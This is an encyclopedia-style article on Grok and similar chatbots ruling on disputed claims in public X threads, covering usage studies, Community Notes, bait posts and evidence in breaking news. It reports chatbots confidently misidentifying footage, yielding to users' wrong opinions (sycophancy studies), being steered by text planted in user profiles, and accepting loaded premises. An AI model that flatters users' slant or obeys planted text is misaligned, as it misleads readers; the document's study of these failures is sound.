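# Chatbots that settle disputed facts in public political arguments on social media

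## How chatbots came to answer questions inside public arguments

An embedded chatbot is built into a social media platform, and users can summon it into a public thread, where everyone can read its reply. The best known is Grok, made by the American company xAI. It answers on X (formerly Twitter) when someone writes "@grok" in a post. Elon Musk controls both xAI and X. People ask Grok for jokes, translations and opinions on football, and to settle factual arguments, often about a war or a politician. A verification request is a post that asks the chatbot whether another post is true, usually in the words "@grok is this true?" The verdict is the chatbot's judgement on the claim, which can be true, false, mixed or declined.

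In one such exchange, on 8 March 2026, in the second week of a war between Iran and a US-Israeli coalition, a Turkish-language account posted a video of a burning building and wrote that it showed firefighting in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. Other users asked Grok about it. Grok publicly replied that the video showed "firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building" and linked the scene to reports of missile debris. The building was in Glasgow, where a large fire had broken out at Central Station, according to *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, an article by the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ. In a later reply, Grok dated the fire to 2024 but still placed it in Tel Aviv. The first reply has since disappeared from X.

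### From the tag to the reply

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, divide an exchange with Grok into a target (the post in question), a prompt (the post that tags Grok) and a reply. They collected 169,137 prompts and their replies from March to May 2025. In 79.8% of cases the prompt was a reply in an existing thread, and in the rest it started a new one. The target can also be a reply, deep in a thread below the post that started the argument, but most targets of verification requests are not. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, gathered 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026, and only 15.5% of the targets still online were replies.

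A user who asks "Is this true?" doesn't say what "this" is, so the model needs the post above the question and sometimes several more. Every reply on X includes an identifier for the post that started its thread, which lets software collect the whole conversation. According to Lee's *Grok will share detailed responses from X's API*, Grok can reproduce much of the data that X's programming interface returns about a post or an account, but it cannot reach direct messages or likes. A system prompt for Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025, lists tools for fetching a thread, viewing an image and viewing a video. The prompt comes from a copy on a third-party website, Jiangren, so it is weak evidence of what the account on X runs today. The model also may not use every tool it has. In the Glasgow case, the reply repeated the location from the post's caption, and an outsider cannot tell whether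 the model examined the frames.

The model first processes its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts before every question. In May 2025 xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt, and the instructions it released then told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", as TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* recounts. xAI has revised them repeatedly since. The published text does not always match the text in use. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for a run of antisemitic replies was missing from the published history.

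The next step is retrieval, which means searching the web or the platform for material to base an answer on. According to X's help page, Grok determines whether to search public posts on X and whether to run a live web search. The Grok 4 prompt lists several search tools, including one that finds X posts by keyword and one that finds them by meaning, even if the wording differs. The model can call several tools at once. The results are added to the model's input, which already contains the thread and the system prompt.

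The model writes its reply from that text one word or word fragment at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation. Good search results make a correct continuation more likely but don't guarantee that the reply will match them, and X warns that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information". Readers of the thread see only the finished reply. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict without mentioning any source. So in most cases readers can't quickly tell what the model retrieved, or whether it retrieved anything.

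The median reply in the same sample appeared 59 seconds after the request, and half of all replies took between 45 and 75 seconds.

### A public answer and a private chat

Most people use chatbots in private, where only the person who asked reads the answer and can rephrase the question or drop the matter if the answer seems wrong. When a chatbot replies under a post on X, its readers also include the person who wrote the disputed post, whoever is arguing with them, and anyone who scrolls past, and some of these readers want the chatbot to side with them.

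In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues studied how answering in public threads changes the chatbot's role. They sampled 41,735 exchanges between August and November 2025, read about a thousand of them closely in their full threads, and sorted them by the role Grok played. Most often Grok supplied information, much as in private chat, but it also took on roles specific to disputes. It acted as a "truth arbiter" when several users contested a question, as an advocate when a user wanted ammunition against someone else, and as an adversary when it opposed the person who had tagged it. Users requested fact-checks more often deep in threads, where an argument was already under way, and opinions or creative work more often at the top.

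Even careful readers can find it hard to tell whether a user wants information or backing in an argument, because the words can be identical in both cases. When pairs of researchers in this study independently labelled the same exchanges, this was one of their common disagreements.

Mei and colleagues found that half of the Grok replies they checked had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, and Bobek and colleagues also found that replies usually reach small audiences. But a reply can still spread quickly, as a wrong one about a photograph from Gaza did in July 2025, according to RTÉ. Users who repeated it called for the authentic picture to be labelled as misinformation.

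### From a new button to a wartime habit

xAI first released Grok in November 2023 to paying subscribers of X, and opened it to free users, with limits, in December 2024. At that stage it was a private assistant inside the app. The change came on 7 March 2025, when Musk announced that users could now reply to any post with "@grok" and get an answer in the thread. KOCPC (2025), a Taiwanese technology site, recorded one of the first uses. A user asked "@grok is this true?" about the announcement itself, and Grok confirmed it.

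At first, users could tag Grok in posts on X with only a few restrictions, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, although Grok failed to answer a follow-up in the German outlet's own test. Mei and colleagues report that the feature opened to all users in early August 2025, with tighter limits for people who did not pay. xAI did not disclose the limits.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, runs an account called @AskPerplexity that answers users who tag it, as Grok does. The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* reported that Indian fact-checkers had seen users turn to both. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity.

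Neither xAI nor X had presented Grok mainly as a fact-checking tool, but users began to treat it as one, and the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 sped this up. Recycled footage and AI-generated videos of strikes flooded X, and *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab in Washington, documented users asking the chatbot to sort them out. DFRLab also noted that platforms were loosening their own moderation at the time. Meta, for example, was replacing earlier measures with user-written notes. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) goes further and describes social media companies as having moved from human fact-checkers to embedded chatbots. That description fits X better than Meta, whose assistant on Instagram answers in private.

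The larger war began on 28 February 2026 with a US and Israeli attack on Iran and lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. ASL19 judged in *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) that manipulated content reached far more people than in earlier conflicts. Mentions of Grok rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on the first day of the war, according to data that RTÉ exported from a monitoring tool. On 5 March, after the surge had started, Musk urged people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post".

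Also on 28 February, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. RTÉ reports that it killed at least 160 people, the vast majority of them young children. Analyses by the New York Times, Reuters, the investigative group Bellingcat and others suggest that US forces fired the missiles. At the time, some X users claimed that the school had not been hit.

### The service at the end of 2026

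xAI became a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and changed its name twice afterwards; since October it has been SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. X belongs to it. The company that trains the model therefore also writes its instructions and owns the platform where the arguments take place. Its newest model is Grok 4.7, released on 21 September 2026. Most of the research on Grok's public replies covers models that are a year or more older, so its figures describe how people use the service more reliably than they describe what the current model can do.

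Grok does not always reply to users who tag it. Mei and colleagues found that it replied to about 62% of the posts that addressed it between August and November 2025. Wack and Warren, writing in October 2026, report that when demand is high, only subscribers to X Premium, the paid tier, get replies. That restriction did not exist when they collected their data at the start of the year. The restriction matters most during breaking news, when demand peaks and the people asking have the fewest other sources.

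Public tagging remains unusual. According to Bobek and colleagues, most assistants on social platforms work only in private conversations, as Meta AI does on Instagram. The large studies of public replies all use data from X, so their findings may not apply to Threads, Meta's rival to X, or to Weibo in China, where the users, rules and owners differ.

### How many people ask

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, contains the broadest count of verification requests, which they have revised several times. The September 2026 version, as Wack and Warren cite it, gives 1,555,275 requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. An earlier version gave 1,671,841 for the same period, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, "@grok is this true?" was the most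 common message to Grok in the six months after it became available in threads.

Other researchers found larger shares. Bobek and colleagues classed 17.8% of prompts as verification, and Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% of exchanges as fact-checking. Both teams used a language model to classify each exchange by purpose, in context. They sampled only posts that Grok had answered, so requests that got no reply are missing. They also covered many languages and different months. Depending on the definition, between about one in thirteen and one in five interactions is a request to check something. Mei and colleagues found more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025 alone.

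Politics was the most common topic in Bobek and colleagues' sample, appearing in 38.0% of exchanges, while war appeared in 9.5%. In Wack and Warren's study, a simple keyword program labeled 15% of the posts that users wanted checked as war and geopolitics, and another 15% as politics and government. The true shares are probably higher, because the program left about two in five posts without a topic.

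Most people who question chatbots in public arguments seem to do so rarely. In Bobek and colleagues' data, 76.8% of users appear only once. The true share of one-time users is likely smaller, because a random sample of posts will miss many repeat uses.

### Fact-checkers and Community Notes

Social media already had two ways of checking claims before chatbots. One was professional fact-checkers, the journalists and organisations that check public claims by a published method. Many belong to the International Fact-Checking Network or its European counterpart, which hold members to common standards. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and most of those turn out to be false. Wack and Warren found that 8% of the verdicts from 39 such organisations between 1995 and 2025 were "true". A chatbot, by contrast, answers whatever users ask it. Of the posts Grok rated true or false, it rated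 51.4% true, though its verdicts are sometimes wrong. In one test, the verdicts of an older model, Grok 3, matched a professional fact-checker's on 57.9% of posts, slightly less often than fact-checkers' verdicts matched each other.

Community Notes is X's own system, and volunteers write and rate its notes. A user who meets the enrolment threshold can write a short note that classifies a post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading" and gives an explanation with links. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, because under a simple majority rule the larger political camp could get any note it liked shown.

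A statistical model makes that idea workable. In its basic form it tries to predict the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*:

rating ≈ μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is a constant, i<sub>u</sub> measures how generous the rater is in general, and i<sub>n</sub> measures how helpful the note is to everyone. The terms f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint, which the program infers from patterns in the ratings, without any data on the raters' politics. If one side rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, the product f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub> can account for the difference, so i<sub>n</sub> stays low and the note stays hidden. When both sides rate a note highly, viewpoint can't account for the ratings, so i<sub>n</sub> rises. X displays the note under the post once i<sub>n</sub> is high enough.

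X displays a Community Note only if it calls the post misleading, however highly people rate it. Wack and Warren checked the August 2026 version of the public scoring code and found that both rules for displaying a note exclude every note marked "not misleading". Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them. A user who doubts a true post can therefore get confirmation from Grok but not from a displayed Community Note.

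The agreement requirement delays notes and reduces how many are displayed. Wack and Warren compared the two systems on 29,294 posts that someone had asked Grok to check. Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of them, and 3.3% had a note on display. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Some of the gap arises because true posts need no warning, but even among posts that Grok judged false, only 7.0% had a displayed note. Everyone could see Grok's wrong answer about the Glasgow video. According to RTÉ, a note already said that the fire was not in Tel Aviv, but only certain users could see it, most likely because it still lacked the ratings it needed.

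Grok may also be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes. In a working paper reported by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected the trend in Community Notes from the three months before Grok's launch in threads and compared it with what followed. Requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short base for a trend, and other things about X were changing in 2025, so the comparison at best suggests that Grok caused the drop. Renault and his co-authors saw a similar drop and said that their data could not establish the cause. X also began allowing AI contributors to write notes in September 2025, and by January 2026 they were writing about 18% of the notes rated "helpful".

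## Working out what is being asked, and whether to answer

A user who writes "@grok is this true?" asks for one verdict, but a single sentence in a political argument often contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false. Take an invented post about the strike on the school in Minab: "America deliberately bombed a girls' school and killed 160 children." It contains four claims that need separate checks:

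- an event: a strike hit a girls' school in Minab
- a number: 160 children died
- a culprit: US forces carried out the strike
- a motive: they meant to hit a school

The number in the post is close to RTÉ's, but RTÉ's includes adults. The analyses that point to US missiles do not show what the people who fired them believed they were hitting. Establishing that would require orders, target lists or testimony. If the chatbot answered only "true", it would endorse the whole post, including the claim about motive, but answering only "false" would help the users who were denying that the school had been hit at all.

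A workable rule is to split a post wherever one part could be false while another stays true. Checking the event first also makes sense, because the other claims depend on it.

Pictures and quotations add further claims. A reader may doubt that a captioned video is authentic or that it shows what the caption describes. A reader may also doubt that a politician said the quoted words, or accept the quotation but doubt that it is true. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort answered requests by what was in dispute. It classed 89.8% as disputes over a stated claim, 5% over whether an image or video was authentic, and 4.6% over who said something. The model classified requests from Grok's answers, so if a user doubted a video and Grok discussed only the caption, the request probably counted as a dispute over a claim.

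### What people ask for

When Bobek and colleagues sorted the exchanges in their sample by purpose, verification came second:

| Purpose | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 36.6% | "What is this movie about?" |
| Verification | 17.8% | "Is this real?" |
| Debate | 12.5% | "Who is right?" |
| Humour | 9.9% | "Based on my posts, roast me" |
| Content understanding | 4.4% | "Explain this post" |
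| Harassment | 0.4% | "Define woke for this idiot" |

The rest were casual chat, image generation and prompts that fitted nowhere else.

Gemma 3, a Google model, labelled each exchange with exactly one purpose, based on the prompt, Grok's reply and, where available, one earlier post, along with any images and video stills. Two research assistants then labelled 500 of the exchanges by hand. The model's balanced accuracy against their labels averaged 0.767, where guessing scores about 0.5. The assistants' agreement with each other had a Cohen's kappa of 0.673, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The shares are therefore approximate. A single label also can't capture mixed purposes. "Define woke for this idiot", for example, is both a request for a definition and an insult, so the 0.4% doesn't measure the share of requests with some hostility in them.

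People who used Grok more than once in the sample were more argumentative. Debate made up 18.6% of their prompts, compared with 10.3% for people who appeared once, and verification made up 15%, compared with 20.2%.

Mei and colleagues allowed several labels per exchange, which captures more of the arguing. In 18.9% of exchanges the user wanted Grok to support their point, and in 13.5% the user debated Grok itself. When the researchers gave each exchange a single social role, Grok was most often an "oracle" that answers general questions (34.6%). It was an advocate for one side in 19.4% of exchanges, an adversary in 12.2% and a truth arbiter in 11.2%. So people asked Grok for support more often than for a ruling on a disputed fact. Among users whose profiles centred on political identity or on patriotism and conservatism, Grok was an advocate in more than 30% of exchanges.

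Some of these users opened with phrases like "am I not right that", while others built a case in steps. One asked Grok to explain the idiom "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why it was relevant to people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Neither question looks like an accusation on its own, which is a good reason to give the model the whole thread.

Users also treated Grok as a participant with a personality and loyalties. Some thanked it for correcting rumours and asked it to tell off people who had posted abuse, which it usually did. Others attacked it as a mouthpiece for Elon Musk or the mainstream media.

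Some questions also have no factual answer. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. In one thread, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates Grok would choose on "Competence, Capacity, and Credibility". Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge", citing a cleaner record. The candidates' records can be checked, but each voter decides how much each quality should count. The researchers concluded from reading such threads that users rarely ask neutral, fact-seeking questions. That seems too strong for Grok's use in general, given how many plain information requests Bobek and colleagues found, but it may hold for the heated political topics that dominate this collection.

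### Requests made in bad faith

Some users tag the bot to mock a poster. They may be sure that the post is absurd and want an audience to see it corrected. The model that coded Wack and Warren's sample classed 24.4% of requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

People who ask a chatbot a question they can already answer may have a harmless reason. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that corrected misinformation, half written directly by users and half made through Grok. Within 24 hours, 72% of the direct corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of those made through Grok had. The sample is small, and people who tag a bot may differ from people who correct others themselves. Still, the result suggests a sensible motive for asking, which is to correct a false claim without being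 attacked for it.

Other posts are designed as bait. *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026), from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes an account on X that posts invented New York Post headlines as screenshots. Its profile is labeled "parody & satire", but many of the screenshots have no watermark linking them to the account. The captions typically tag Grok and often contradict the headline, as if the poster had caught the newspaper lying.

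On 26 September 2026 the account posted a fake newspaper headline about terrorists slashing a Jewish teacher with knives. The caption said the teacher had been caught faking the attack, and ended "@grok yes or no". The accompanying photograph came from a 2016 magazine article about kidney donation. Answering "yes" would endorse the accusation against the teacher, while "no" could be taken as confirmation that the headline and the picture were genuine. The post raises at least four questions: whether the newspaper ran the headline, whether such an attack took place, whether anyone faked it, and whom the photograph shows.

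Another screenshot from the same day showed a man who had supposedly rewritten Australia's rules on abortion, gay sex and marijuana. The caption asked Grok to start with "the religious background". This is a trap even if Grok answers accurately, because stating the man's religion would suggest that it explained his politics, which is what the poster wanted. Lead Stories had debunked a similar fake days earlier, in *New York Post Did NOT Publish Article About Jewish Student's Dorm Door* (2026).

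Loaded questions work in a similar way but need no forged image. The question "When did the army admit that it bombed the school?" assumes that the army admitted it, and any reply that gives a date implies the same. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Language models have trouble rejecting false presuppositions in political questions, according to *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025).

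Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok rarely confronted or refused people who were trying to provoke it. It usually gave a factual answer and then changed the subject, which worked well on a frivolous question about whether AI can drink alcohol. Grok did sometimes object. In one exchange, a user asked how a cartoon character would deal with "jewish subversion" in her kingdom. Grok first described how bravely she would "tackle any subversion", and only then objected that the phrase belonged to "conspiracy stuff". A reader who stopped after the first sentences would have seen an answer that accepted the premise.

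Text outside the thread can influence a chatbot's reply. In August 2026, users influenced what Grok posted by planting text in their profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026).

### Do models give way to the user's slant?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) measured it in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, using questions with a single correct answer, such as those in trivia and science quizzes. They put about 42,000 questions to 14 models, first alone and then with a correct or incorrect opinion that was worded in 21 ways. Every model did best when the user suggested the right answer and worst when the user suggested a wrong one.

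Accuracy fell most with the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy was 28%, compared with 57% when the user gave no opinion. Part of that drop may be an artefact of the wording, because a model that repeats X has arguably answered the question it was asked. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 percentage points. A hedged opinion ("I am not very sure") had the least effect. Claims of expertise by the user and pressure to get the answer right added little to the effect of the opinion itself. An earlier paper, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), also found that a user's claimed expertise hardly mattered, while a bare opinion led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

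The wording of a question can change a chatbot's answer even when the user states no opinion. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contentious policies in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in politically charged terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also moved its answers towards that user's side. The questions were about policy, where a shift in emphasis is not necessarily an error, so these figures don't measure how often models get fact-checks wrong.

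Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy on X. Grok often defended its answers against angry users, with phrases like "I stand by the facts", and changed its position when it recognised a mistake. However, they formed this impression from reading threads and did not count cases, and it is easier to notice a chatbot resisting a user than agreeing with one who is wrong. Seo and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which did not include Grok, and the models answered without search. Larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions. It is reasonable to expect a current Grok with good search results to do better than the models in the quiz, but the slant of a request may still have an effect.

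### Four ways to respond

A chatbot can answer the literal question, restate it neutrally, answer only the part that evidence can settle, or decline.

A literal answer works when a post makes one clear claim. The user gets what they asked for, and everyone in the thread can see which claim the verdict refers to. A literal answer fails when the post bundles several claims together, or when the question is bait and the asker has already decided what each possible answer will seem to mean.

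Restating the question ("The claim here is that US forces hit the school on purpose") tells readers which claim the verdict covers, and it can remove an insult or a false premise. One reason to do this before searching is that, in the experiments, models were more accurate with no opinion in the prompt than with a wrong one. They were most accurate with a correct one, so removing the user's view can discard a useful lead, though a search may recover it. Neutral wording isn't always available, for example when a chatbot has to choose a term for migrants. A restatement can also replace a hard question with an easier one, which the person who asked will notice.

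A chatbot can answer only the checkable part of a post, which supplies facts without ruling on values or undocumented motives. For the Minab post, a reply could confirm the strike, correct "160 children" to at least 160 people, most of them children, and report that several analyses point to US missiles. It should then state that this evidence does not establish intent, because readers could take silence about the motive as agreement. If everyone in the thread already accepts that the strike happened and is arguing only about intent, confirming these facts would make the poster seem right about intent, even though the reply did not settle that question.

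By declining to answer, a chatbot avoids giving a confident answer with no evidence behind it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, declined often, giving stock non-answers to 36 questions in *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories. Grok rarely declines. Of the posts it answered in Wack and Warren's sample, it declined to judge 2.1% and gave a mixed verdict on 20%. Declining can also change how much readers trust a claim. When a chatbot in experiments by He and colleagues labelled true headlines "Unverifiable", average trust in them fell by 0.63 points in one study and rose by 0.19 in the other. A fall in trust harms a reader who only wanted confirmation of a true post.

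For most political posts, the best default is probably to restate the claim, answer the parts that can be checked and say plainly what remains unanswered, even though the reply will be longer than the "yes" or "no" the user wanted. Outright refusal is better kept for requests with nothing to check, or for bait where any direct answer would help the provocation succeed. Even then, the chatbot can often supply a useful fact. Under the screenshot about the teacher, it could reply that the New York Post never published the headline and that the photograph comes from an article about kidney donation, without answering "yes" or "no".

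## Finding evidence while events are still unfolding

An hour after a missile strike, thousands of people may be posting about it but few know what it hit, so a chatbot that searches X will find plenty of posts and few reliable reports. In Bobek and colleagues' data, users requested verification a median of 6 hours after a post appeared. Where contributors wrote a Community Note, the median delay was 10 hours for the first note and 21 hours for the first note that X displayed. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually had a displayed note, someone had asked Grok about the post before the note appeared.

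Professional fact-checkers take longer still. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections on Twitter. The median fact-check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, and on average 79% of the posts spreading a rumour were already up by then. Fact-checkers covered 63 of the rumours, including all nine about statistically improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about people being prevented from voting.

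### What each source can establish

News agencies are usually the best source in the first hours, but they cover events rather than the particular posts users ask about. An accurate report that missiles hit Tel Aviv can leave it unclear whether a given video shows the damage. Early reports also go out of date quickly, and a search may return the first version of a story after the agency has corrected it.

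Officials may know more about a strike than anyone else, but they have reasons to misdescribe it. A government's statement is better evidence of what the government claims than of what happened. The chatbot also has to work out who is an official. In June 2025, DFRLab found that Grok had called an X account named Daily Iran Military "the official account of Iran's military" in one reply and denied it in another. Its profile carried the label "Commentary account". It also had a blue check mark, which Twitter once gave to accounts it had verified and which now comes with a Premium subscription.

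Community Notes are more useful because they address a specific post. But a proposed note is much weaker evidence than a displayed one, since it may be the work of one person or AI program. Early on, proposed notes are far more common than displayed ones. When someone first asked Grok about each post in Wack and Warren's sample, contributors had already written notes on roughly 2,080 of the posts, but X was displaying notes on only 55.

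Other posts on X are the most plentiful source and the hardest to use. Some come from people who saw the strike. Many more repeat a claim or clip from elsewhere, so a hundred posts may all come from a single upload. DFRLab found that Grok's replies in the first days of the 2025 war closely reflected the dominant narratives on X.

A professional fact-check is often the best evidence, because it examines the exact claim and explains how the fact-checker reached the verdict. When none exists yet, a search may bring up a fact-check of an older, similar claim, and the model can wrongly apply its verdict to the new claim.

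### The video of the ruined airport

DFRLab studied Grok's use of these sources during the conflict between Israel and Iran. It collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025. More than 80% were in English and about a tenth in Arabic. GPT-4.1, a language model, flagged nearly 130,000 of the posts as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

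The researchers then looked closely at a few cases. In one, a user posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, presented it as Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv, and challenged others to check it with Grok. The video got more than 6.8 million views. The uploader tagged Grok himself, and Grok contradicted him. Other users kept asking Grok about the video, 353 times in all, and it answered 312 of the requests.

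The answers were inconsistent, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that the airport had been destroyed, while others confirmed the damage and attributed it to a real Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion on 4 May. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, or 34% counting those that accepted the damage but named another airport.

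The earliest screenshot showing the note dates from 2:39 pm US Eastern time. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. Grok's accuracy improved, although some later replies still treated the footage as real. The speed of the change suggests that the note caused most of the improvement. It also means that Grok could already use good evidence but had lacked it until then.

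In another case, Grok gave a wrong answer based on accurate journalism. Users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after an Iranian strike. Grok replied several times that the video appeared to be real, relying on current reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN that covered the strikes but not the video.

A little probability explains why the inference fails. How far a news report should raise confidence in a video depends on this ratio:

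P(report of a strike | the video is genuine) ÷ P(report of a strike | the video is fake)

If the video is genuine, the strike happened, and the probability of a report about it is close to 1. But people who fake war footage tend to fake strikes that are already in the news, so the probability of a report is also high if the video is fake. The ratio of the first probability to the second is therefore only slightly above 1, and the report barely changes the odds that the video is real. A report about the video itself would change them much more.

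Grok did better on a claim that had no footage attached. A post seen more than four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. The person who wrote it had posted the same thing earlier as an April Fools' joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's responses, and in all of them Grok replied that it could not verify the claim.

DFRLab did not estimate an error rate for all 130,000 posts, and its detailed percentages concern a single video. The study also predates Grok 4. It is better evidence of how these errors arise than of how often they occur now.

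### What professional fact-checks add

ASL19 counted how often Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's own project and the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network. Grok mentioned Factnameh 3 times on 27 February 2026, the day before the larger war began, then 147 times on the first day of the war and 214 times on the second. By 8 April the total was 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations over those weeks.

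Many of the replies concerned the school in Minab. Some posts claimed that footage of the damage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh began checking the material within hours and traced key footage to the school. Grok repeatedly cited this work, so an organisation whose staff read Persian and know Iran could reach people who asked questions in languages it doesn't publish in.

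The number is small, though, compared with the 1.8 million mentions of Grok on the first day of the war alone. ASL19 also counted only replies that named Factnameh, and did not measure how many of those were correct or what Grok answered when it failed to find a fact-check.

Some fact-checkers block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI services. If a chatbot's search depends on a blocked crawler, the chatbot may be unable to retrieve their articles. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. It recommends that fact-checkers review their crawler settings and use ClaimReview, a standard markup that labels the claim and the verdict so that software can identify them.

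The largest test of how much such material helps is a Stanford-led study by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models 6,137 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not enough information".

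The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that were right, and recall is the share of claims with that rating that the model found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average over the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1. In the curated condition, the researchers searched a database of summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the closest matches. These are the scores for three models, with six summaries per claim:

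| Model | Claim only | With web search | With summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Without search or summaries, the models scored poorly, and versions built for longer reasoning scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models but slightly lowered those of Google's. Summaries raised every model's score, by 233% on average. The smallest model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, still scored only 0.44 at best.

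DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. The experiment supports the claim about access better than the claim about reasoning. The six summaries given to a model included the right one in 98% of cases, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict. Search offered a similar shortcut, since GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

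There is usually no such article to find in breaking news. The researchers did not test that situation, but their results on abstention are the most relevant to it. Models were supposed to answer "Not enough information" when the matching summary was missing, but they were poor at recognising when this was the case and rated about 90% of all claims. All 15 models tested are now old, and none was Grok. A current model may well abstain more sensibly, but these results are no reason to expect it to score highly in the first hours of a war.

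### When the evidence is circular

On 18 October 2025, the American channel MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of a "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration in Boston. An AI program that writes Community Notes proposed a note dating the footage to 2017. BBC Verify, quoted in The Alaska Current (2025), found that the note had three links about protests in 2017, none of which supported the claim. The note was never displayed, but Grok made the same claim repeatedly, apparently because it had retrieved the note.

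Users then posted screenshots of the note and of Grok's replies as evidence of fraud. Lead Stories documented that one of these posts still showed the words "Not shown on X. Needs ratings" above the note. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the accusation to his followers. PolitiFact rated it false after confirming that four Boston-area television stations had shown similar views of the crowd that day. The program that wrote the note eventually corrected itself, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

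Someone who searched X at the height of this would have found a note, a chatbot's verdict, a senator and many angry posts all agreeing that the footage was old, but none of them had independent evidence for it. A chatbot can later retrieve its own replies, directly or through people who repeat them, so an early mistake can look better supported each time someone asks.

Grok has retrieved its own words in other settings. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said that Grok 4 had been giving an offensive answer when asked for its surname because it had none, searched the web, and found a viral meme about an earlier episode in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI changed the system prompt so that answers would come from independent analysis and "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok". That instruction covers opinions, but it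 doesn't clearly cover a factual claim that Grok made a day earlier and that many users have since repeated in their own words.

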